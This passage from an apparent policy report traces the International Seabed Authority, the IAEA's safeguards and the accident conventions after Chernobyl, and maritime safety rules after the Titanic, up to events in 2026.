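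Researchers could also compare weapons that states banned early with similar weapons that they did not. If early law helps, binding rules should come sooner after first use for the weapons banned early. Binding rules on gas came ten years after its use at Ypres, with the Geneva Protocol. Rules on bombing from aeroplanes took 66 years, although states had first addressed it in 1899. Landmines had no early ban, and about half a century passed between their mass use in the Second World War and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. These cases show no clear advantage to acting early, but three are far too few to settle the question, and the weapons differ in many other ways.

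The best test of the view that states give up only weapons they do not need would be a banned weapon that later became valuable to a party at war. Lasers may provide such a test, because armies are now mounting powerful lasers on vehicles and ships to shoot down drones, and many of these could also blind people. If a hard-pressed army had good reason to use them to blind enemy soldiers and still refused, that would be strong evidence against the view.

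## The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, known in law as the Area. It is based in Kingston, Jamaica, and has more than 170 members. Governments have rarely built such an extensive regulator before its industry existed. The Authority has had a council, an assembly and an expert commission since the 1990s, but nobody has mined the Area commercially. The United States is not a member, and in late 2026 it was close to deciding whether to let a company start mining there without the Authority's permission.

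### The common heritage of mankind

In 1873 the British survey ship HMS *Challenger* dredged up polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie loose on the mud several kilometres below the surface, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1965 John Mero, an American mining engineer, argued in a book that companies could soon collect them at a profit.

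Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, took up the idea in November 1967. He feared that rich countries would divide the ocean floor among themselves, and he proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Under his proposal, no state could claim it, and poor countries would receive most of the income. Pardo estimated that an agency licensing seabed minerals, including oil, could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975.

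In December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the principle in a declaration, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. The declaration left the questions of who would mine and how to divide the money to a later treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 borrowed the principle.

### Part XI and the American refusal

Countries negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982, while a seabed mining industry seemed to be emerging. In a 1978 trial, an international consortium lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. The negotiators therefore wrote Part XI of the convention, on the deep seabed, in great detail. A company applying for a contract had to survey two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own.

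Countries that mined nickel and copper on land feared competition from cheap seabed metal, so Part XI also capped seabed production. The cap for a given year was the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth since. If consumption rose by 30,000 tonnes a year, all seabed mines together could produce 168,000 tonnes of nickel in their first year, with 150,000 tonnes allowed for the earlier growth and 18,000 for that year's growth.

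President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He objected to the production cap, to rules that made companies sell their technology to the Enterprise, and to a clause under which three-quarters of the parties could later change the mining terms for everyone. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 already let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies in international waters until a suitable treaty took effect, and several other industrial countries passed similar laws. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but metal prices had fallen and nobody went on to mine.

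### The 1994 agreement

By 1990 so many developing countries had ratified the convention that it was likely to enter into force without most of the states able to mine the seabed or pay for the Authority. The UN secretary-general began informal talks to prevent this. On 28 July 1994 the talks produced an agreement that officially "implements" Part XI but rewrites much of it.

| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
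|---|---|---|
| Production | Capped for 25 years | No cap |
| Technology | Companies must offer to sell theirs to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Paying for the Enterprise | Members lend it money for its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Contractors' fees | $1 million a year from the start | A yearly fee, set by the Council, once commercial mining begins |
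| Later changes to the mining terms | Three-quarters of the parties could bind the rest | That power dropped |

The convention entered into force and the Authority came into existence on 16 November 1994. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within three years. President Bill Clinton sent both texts to the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. A committee endorsed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on them.

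Changing the terms for seabed mining in 1994 was fairly easy because there were no mines yet, so no companies had profits to defend under the old terms. But the United States, whose objections had shaped the new terms, still did not join.

### How the Authority grants a contract

All members sit in the Assembly, which sets the budget and general policy. The Council has 36 members and makes most of the important decisions, with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission that now has 41 experts. A company must find a member state to sponsor it and supervise its conduct. An exploration contract lasts fifteen years, and the Council can extend it by five years at a time. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a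 campaign group.

In 1994 the industrial states made it hard for the Council to refuse a mine. If the commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of four blocs. Three of the blocs, representing large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters from mines on land, have only four seats each. If 34 of the 36 members voted to reject a mine and the other two both sat in the consumers' bloc, that bloc would split two against two and the mine would go ahead. The rules for mining, however, need consensus, so a single Council member can delay them indefinitely.

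The Authority has to organise mining for the benefit of humankind and also protect the ocean from it. Critics see a conflict of interest, since the Authority would collect royalties from the mines it approved. The two duties need not conflict if mining does little damage, but the evidence so far is not very reassuring. When British researchers returned in 2023 to a strip of seabed where a company had tested machinery in 1979, they could still see the tracks. Some small animals had come back, but few of the larger ones that live fixed to the bottom. The Authority has closed thirteen large zones in the Clarion-Clipperton region to mining, the first nine in 2012.

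### Nauru and the two-year clause

Industrial states also worried in 1994 that the Council might prevent mining by never writing the rules for it. The agreement therefore lets a member ask the Council to finish the rules within two years if one of the member's companies intends to apply for a mining contract. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is waiting, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan under the convention and whatever rules exist.

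In June 2021, Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used the clause on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which belongs to a Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. NORI's contract covers sites that earlier applicants had surveyed and handed over for developing countries. The drafters wanted those countries to take part in mining, but did not foresee a foreign firm reaching the sites through a small state's sponsorship. The Council is still debating how much "effective control" a sponsor must have over its contractor.

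The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a mining code. The pandemic had disrupted meetings, members disagreed about royalties, inspections and environmental limits, and under the consensus rule none of them could be outvoted. Missing the date had no immediate consequence, because NORI had not applied to mine. Governments disputed whether the clause would oblige them to approve an application or only to consider it. In March the Council had stated that nobody should mine commercially before the rules were ready, and in July it set a new target of 2025.

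Nauru's request made mining seem much closer, which also mobilised opponents. Palau and a few other Pacific states began calling for a moratorium in 2022. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*). The Authority has not adopted one.

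### The American route

In March 2025, while the Council was meeting, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 Act. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits in American waters and beyond. The order was partly a response to competition from China for minerals (Wieffering, 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*).

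The United States holds that a country outside the convention may mine the high seas just as it may fish there. The Authority's members answer that the common heritage principle binds every country. The United States voted for the principle in 1970 but has rejected the Authority's monopoly since 1982. No court has ruled on whether countries outside the convention may mine there.

In July 2025, NOAA proposed changes to its permit rules, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a direct response to the order. The changes let a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, whereas before it had to explore first. The Metals Company filed a combined application in early 2026, and NOAA judged it to be in "substantial compliance" with the law that March, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance*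 (2026). NOAA later found the application in full compliance. The remaining steps included certification and a draft environmental impact statement for public comment, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*. The government published the application in August.

None of these findings allows anyone to mine. NOAA has also certified the company's application to explore a second area, which the company thinks holds about a billion tonnes of nodules, but certification only moves an application into full review (Oceanographic Magazine). On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without releasing the relevant studies, according to their press release, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*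 (2026). Another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

The Metals Company said in November that it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had appeared by 5 December. The American government auctioned two seabed leases near American Samoa on 19 November, for $3 million each, but the leased areas lie in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

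### The Authority's response

In July 2025 the Council finished its second reading of the draft code of 107 regulations, but much of the text was still in dispute. It also ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches. All reported no problems, and two called the request unlawful.

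NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these were the chamber's first such cases. On 18 July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to give the companies more information about the procedure behind it. It has not yet ruled on the substance of the cases.

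A few days later the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the contract covers many of the same areas as the American application. Greenpeace protested that data collected under the Authority's contract had gone into that application. France, Germany and others accepted the extension on condition that it did not prejudge the inquiry. The Council was in an awkward position, because the commission had found that NORI met the criteria for renewal, and a refusal during the court case would have looked like punishment before a verdict. But the company now has five more years of exclusive rights under the international system while it applies for much of the same seabed under American law.

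Members also discussed asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. Almost all condemned such mining, but they could not agree on what to ask or how to make the request.

The code did not pass either, although the Authority had promised it by the end of 2026. Delegates made some progress on test mining and defining effective control. They have not settled how to share the income, how to price environmental damage, or whether the code should cover only nodules or also the mineral crusts on underwater mountains and the deposits around hot springs. The Council considered an extra session in October but decided to resume in March 2027. The delay hurts even those who want mining to wait, because contractors' surveys produce much of the data regulators would need to set environmental limits, and many contractors have spent less on exploration than they planned, which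 they blame on the lack of rules.

### Wrong forecasts and a lasting standard

The Authority has survived, and it has gained members in the past year or so. It is still relevant because its mandate covers the activity that companies now propose, but it has no finished code for licensing mines and no power over the United States.

The Authority's effect is harder to judge, because mining the deep seabed would probably have lost money for most of the past thirty years, with or without a regulator. Some behaviour has nonetheless changed. All the industrial countries that had passed their own licensing laws in the early 1980s, except the United States, brought their companies under the Authority. China could have acted independently but holds several of the Authority's contracts. The Metals Company sought to extend NORI's contract while pursuing an American permit, which suggests that it doubted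 the permit alone would be enough.

The forecasts of 1967 to 1982 were badly wrong. The billions that Pardo predicted never came, and in July 2026 a delegate in Kingston worried that mining might earn the Authority "little money", some of which would have to compensate countries that mine on land. The negotiators designed the production cap to protect those countries from an oversupply of seabed nickel, but the oversupply came from Indonesia, which now mines more than half of the world's nickel. Many electric cars use batteries without nickel or cobalt. These mistakes did some damage, because the cap and the rules on technology gave the United States its reasons to refuse the treaty in 1982, but most of the bad terms were removed before anyone had to mine under them.

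The 1994 agreement was still based on the assumption that governments would want mining to go ahead and that the danger was obstruction. It therefore made mining applications hard to refuse and gave impatient applicants a deadline to invoke. Negotiators knew far less about life on the deep seabed than scientists do now. States that would rather wait must work through an institution designed to approve mining, although the consensus rule has in practice given them much of the delay they want.

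Other treaties also left gaps for the Authority to fill. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) points out that the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea left out waste from seabed mining because its drafters expected a seabed regime to deal with it. A mine licensed only by the United States would escape both sets of rules. The article argues that general international law would still oblige the United States to assess and prevent pollution, partly because clouds of sediment drift well beyond the licensed site. The argument is sound in principle, but to enforce that obligation, somebody would have to bring a case and find a court able to hear it.

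The convention has more force over the companies and countries that a miner needs as partners. It bars its parties from recognising title to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. In 2025 The Metals Company planned for Allseas, a Swiss-based firm, to lift its nodules and for a Japanese smelter to process the first of them. Switzerland and Japan are both parties. If NOAA grants the permit, their governments will have to decide whether companies on their territory may lawfully handle the nodules. Without Part XI, they would have no treaty rule on which to base that decision.

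## The International Atomic Energy Agency, between the bomb and the reactor accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. It opened in Vienna in 1957 and has about 180 members. It came too late to prevent the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but only three states had nuclear weapons when it opened, compared with nine today. Most of the spread of nuclear weapons, and all the major accidents at civil power stations, happened later.

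### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed a United Nations authority over the world's uranium. It concluded that inspectors could not be sure of preventing a bomb as long as governments ran their own plants, so the authority would have to own or manage every dangerous plant itself. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

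Within a week Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened their mines and laboratories, whereas under the Soviet plan it would have had to destroy them before anyone had checked the Soviet Union. The UN commission on the subject held about 200 meetings and gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

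Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), doubts that Stalin would have accepted any American offer, since he had ordered his own bomb within days of Hiroshima. A study reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals puts more weight on the plan's weak support in the United States. Even sceptics there had backed international control, but secrecy, muddled policymaking and worries about security weakened that support. In July 1946, for example, Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing even civil nuclear information until effective controls existed. Better American diplomacy might have prolonged the talks, but it could hardly have persuaded Stalin to hand his uranium mines to an international body.

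President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in December 1953, in a speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and plutonium to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful uses. In October 1956, 81 states approved the Agency's statute. It left countries in charge of their own plants and required inspection only of projects that the Agency assisted or that governments chose to place under its checks. The nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons plants to inspectors. In return for accepting inspectors, a country could get fuel, equipment and training.

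Even this narrower Agency had little to do at first. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind: shrinking the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, sharing that material out for peaceful uses, inspecting it, and spreading nuclear knowledge. By 1957 the Agency was unlikely to carry out any of them soon. Uranium was plentiful, the United States inspected its own exports, and scientists had revealed most civil nuclear secrets at a 1955 conference in Geneva. The Agency instead gave developing countries technical assistance and promoted the use of radiation and radioactive materials. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. This modest work kept a staff and a governing board in place until the superpowers, shaken by the Cuban missile crisis, began to agree about inspection.

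### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and how inspectors count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the Agency check all their nuclear material. The treaty also entitles them to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to pursue disarmament. The Soviet Union had proposed a similar system of reports and inspections in 1947, but its version would have covered the superpowers too.

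The Agency calls its checks safeguards, and they work like a financial audit. A plant's opening stock, plus what it receives, minus what it ships, should equal what is left. Suppose a factory that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, which should leave 400. If inspectors measure 395, then 5 kilograms are missing, less than the 8 that the Agency assumes a country would need for a first bomb. But if the measurements of the 8,000 kilograms are accurate only to within 1 per cent, they could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so accounting alone cannot prove or rule out a theft at a plant this large.

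Inspectors put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build a bomb by the end of 1964. Only nine countries have one now, although Fischer estimated in 1997 that 40 to 50 had the technical ability. He thought most of them abstained for political reasons. Some, for instance, relied on an ally's nuclear weapons, and some would have been in more danger with a bomb than without one. The Agency's checks probably helped by assuring governments that their neighbours were abstaining too, but nobody can separate that effect from that of alliances.

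Sharing technology may also have helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. Neither supplier had put the reactor under Agency inspection. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because they were easier to watch and had more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be true, because many countries got research reactors and training but never built a power station. Offering technology brought countries under inspection, but it was safest when every sale required inspection.

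### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s Agency inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. They did not enter other buildings on the site where Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the fuel the Agency was checking and turn it into a bomb between inspections.

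The Agency learned the extent of this work only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when its inspectors gained the same sweeping access as the teams searching for biological weapons. Its earlier audit had been accurate but covered only what Iraq chose to declare.

Over the next two years the Agency's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and the Agency began to use satellite images and intelligence from member states. In 1992 the Agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agency had no way to make it open the sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

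Some new powers needed each state's consent. In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A country that does so must report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site and report its uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect microscopic particles.

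Such particles are hard to clean up completely. In 2003 inspectors found undeclared highly enriched uranium in swipes from Iran. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad. Later tests largely supported that explanation, but the inspectors had learned from the samples where to ask questions.

More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force. Because it is voluntary, a country with something to hide can decline it, though refusing may arouse suspicion. Iran applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. The reform took six years, but it did not require governments to reopen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Agency already had the inspectors and laboratories to carry it out.

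### The treaties that governments refused after Three Mile Island

The Agency had less authority over reactor safety than over weapons. In 1974 it began writing safety codes for power stations, and its board decided that these would only be recommendations.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. The containment building held nearly all the radiation and nobody was physically injured, but the accident frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. Sigvard Eklund, the Agency's director general, proposed two treaties, one requiring countries to warn others promptly of an accident and one on helping each other afterwards. Fischer records that the board turned him down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities were responsible for safety.

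The Agency expanded its codes and started sending teams of experts to review power stations when governments invited them. It published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on accident reporting in 1985. None of this bound the Soviet Union, where accidents in Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl in 1982 had already exposed weaknesses in one type of reactor. Soviet authorities had done little about those weaknesses.

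### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a badly run test. Radiation killed 28 emergency workers and plant staff within three months, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. Wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The reporting guidelines, by then a year old, had not led to a warning.

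Within three weeks, leaders on both sides of the Cold War had called for better warning of accidents. Leaders of the seven largest Western economies did so at a summit in Tokyo on 5 May, and Mikhail Gorbachev on Soviet television on 14 May. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, flew over the wrecked reactor early that month and proposed the two treaties again. This time the board agreed. Government experts drafted both in July and August, and the Agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

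The drafters had the guidelines to work from, and the preamble of the assistance convention (IAEA, 2019) mentions the Agency's earlier work on them. The Soviet Union was already a member of the Agency and had diplomats in Vienna, so nobody had to negotiate over where to meet or whom to invite.

Under the notification convention, a country must immediately tell others about an accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger them. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and any information that would help them protect people. The convention took effect after only a month and has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance convention lets a country request help through the Agency, but other countries may decline. Brazil made the first request in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned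 radiotherapy machine.

Governments give up very little by accepting these duties, and the notification convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no country reported an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it would have had no duty to report a release anyway.

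Rules for building and running reactors took longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It gives countries general duties for civil nuclear power stations, such as having an independent regulator and emergency plans, and requires them to submit reports every three years for the others to question. The drafters left out the Agency's detailed codes because they feared a treaty would freeze standards that needed frequent revision. Engineering help did more for the reactors that worried people most. By 1996, according to a conference that Fischer summarises, operators had largely corrected the design faults behind Chernobyl, with money and advice from abroad.

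### Fukushima and the conditions for agreement

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. The wind blew most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the Agency, proposed that international experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments with large nuclear industries resisted, and the action plan that members endorsed in September 2011 only encouraged countries to invite reviewers. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that countries would have to design new reactors to prevent large releases of radiation and improve old ones towards the same goal. In February 2015 governments adopted this goal in a non-binding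 declaration instead of amending the Convention.

A common explanation for these different outcomes is that a disaster leads to an international agreement only if a competent body already exists, a draft is ready and the harm crosses borders.

| Accident | Competent body | Ready draft | Harm abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No, only a proposal | None | Guidelines |
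| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, the guidelines | Widespread | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Not until the Swiss text of 2013 | Slight | Action plan |

The three accidents fit the explanation but are a weak test of it. The Agency existed each time, so its existence cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Harm abroad could explain the difference, but so could how much the remaining proposals demanded of governments. By 2011 governments already had treaties on warning and assistance, and the proposals still to be agreed would have opened their reactors to foreign reviewers or required expensive changes to old plants.

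The word "only" is also too strong. After the *Titanic* sank, governments agreed on the 1914 convention on safety at sea without any permanent international shipping body.

There is better support for the narrower claim that an existing institution lets governments act faster after a crisis. The Agency had offered nearly the same two treaties in 1979, and governments had refused them. After Chernobyl they wanted the treaties, and they could adopt them in months because they already had a place to negotiate, trusted experts and a text to start from. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme likewise made governments willing to accept inspections that they would probably have rejected a few years earlier. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the Agency at a distance until something went wrong, and then to give it more to do.

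### The operators' associations

Power companies formed their own safety bodies after the first two accidents. In December 1979 American companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because Three Mile Island had shown that one company's mistakes could ruin the market for all of them. That year, customers worldwide ordered eight new reactors and cancelled fourteen earlier orders.

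INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other power companies, rate each station and present the ratings to a meeting of chief executives. A bad rating can also raise a company's insurance costs. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but keeps the public from judging the reports.

At the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked much better after the government regulator shut the plant in 1987. INPO had criticised the station's management for years without much result. The regulator ordered the shutdown after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that their managers had failed, and top executives soon left.

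In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators on similar lines. It also sends teams to review members' power stations, but no worldwide regulator backs it. Fukushima's owner was a member, and after the 2011 accident the association decided to review stations more often and to examine their design and emergency plans more closely.

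### The Agency in 2026

Iran is now the Agency's most serious problem. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, a second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again.

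The IAEA (2026) told its board that it stopped all field work in Iran that February and resumed in early June with a visit to the Bushehr power station. Since June 2025 it has been unable to verify 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, which contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for a bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran still has it and enriches it further.

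In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only one Iranian site, Bushehr, in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites.

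Iran is refusing inspections it is legally bound to accept. But two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that the Agency was inspecting, and other governments may now wonder whether admitting inspectors makes them safer. The world knew the size of Iran's uranium stock in June 2025 because inspectors had measured it. The bombing badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but afterward the Agency could not say where the uranium was.

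The same quarrel blocked agreement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, announced that he would not put the eight-page draft to delegates because there was no consensus.

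The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after disputes in 2015 over a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. Focusing less on those issues might have made agreement possible in 2026, but Viet said other sections of the text also caused difficulties. He called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The legal damage is small, because the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995 and inspections do not depend on a conference document. The political damage is harder to measure, since countries without the bomb use these meetings to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

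War also endangers nuclear power stations in ways the safety conventions were not written to prevent. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station had to use backup diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal. The Agency has set out seven principles for keeping nuclear plants safe in wartime and has stationed experts at Ukrainian power stations, but it cannot make armies follow the principles.

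Governments still want the Agency's inspectors in new nuclear deals, though not always with full powers. In November Rafael Grossi, its director general, praised a proposed agreement for the United States to supply nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at sites Saudi Arabia had declared. Inspectors in Iraq worked under much the same limit before 1991.

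## Regimes built after disasters

Governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but they have usually been much slower. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and the first permanent international inspectorate for chemical weapons did not open until 1997. The other familiar cases are ships, epidemics and landmines, where the rules followed the harm by anywhere from a few years to half a century.

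### Ships after the *Titanic*

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg on 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* puts the dead at more than 800 passengers and 688 crew. The ship was carrying about 2,200 people but had lifeboat places for only 1,178. It still had more boats than British law required. Officials had written the rule in 1894, when the largest liner was less than a third of the *Titanic*'s size, and had set the same requirement for all ships above 10,000 tons.

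Delegates from 13 countries signed a convention in London on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking of the Titanic. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists its main terms, including lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone aboard, regular drills, radio watches, yearly inspections and an international iceberg patrol. Then the First World War began. Only five of the 13 countries ratified the convention, and Britain, one of the five, reserved the right to delay enforcing some terms until the fighting ended. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915 but never did.

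The delay probably led to fewer deaths than it might have. Shipping lines started adding lifeboats within weeks of the sinking because passengers and crews insisted on them. Britain passed its own law in 1914, and the ice patrol began work that year without waiting for the treaty. Some of the haste was harmful. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, an excursion steamer with a history of listing, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago and 844 people died. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts because of the new concern about safety, and the extra weight high on the ship probably made it less stable.

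Governments agreed on a second version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in 1929. It took effect in 1933, 21 years after the *Titanic* sank. They wrote a third version in 1948 and a fourth in 1960. A permanent United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), had opened in 1958.

The new agency could get governments to agree on changes but had trouble bringing them into force. An amendment to the 1960 convention needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. In November 1965 the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* caught fire and sank while sailing from Miami to the Bahamas, and about 90 people died. Governments adopted stricter fire rules for passenger ships the following year. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Many governments had probably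 just not completed the paperwork.

The 1974 convention began counting a government's silence as acceptance of amendments to most of the technical rules. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or a group that owns at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object first. The convention now has 168 parties. If 88 of them accepted an amendment and the other 80 did nothing, it would fail under the old rule, which would require 112 acceptances, but pass under the new one because nobody had objected. Stopping it would take 57 objections, or fewer from countries with very large fleets.

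The International Maritime Organization (IMO) reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The fire rules that followed the *Yarmouth Castle* became binding only in May 1980, as part of the 1974 convention, more than fourteen years after the ship burned. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Governments adopted rules on door monitoring and emergency lighting in April 1988, and these took effect in October 1989, two years and seven months after the accident.

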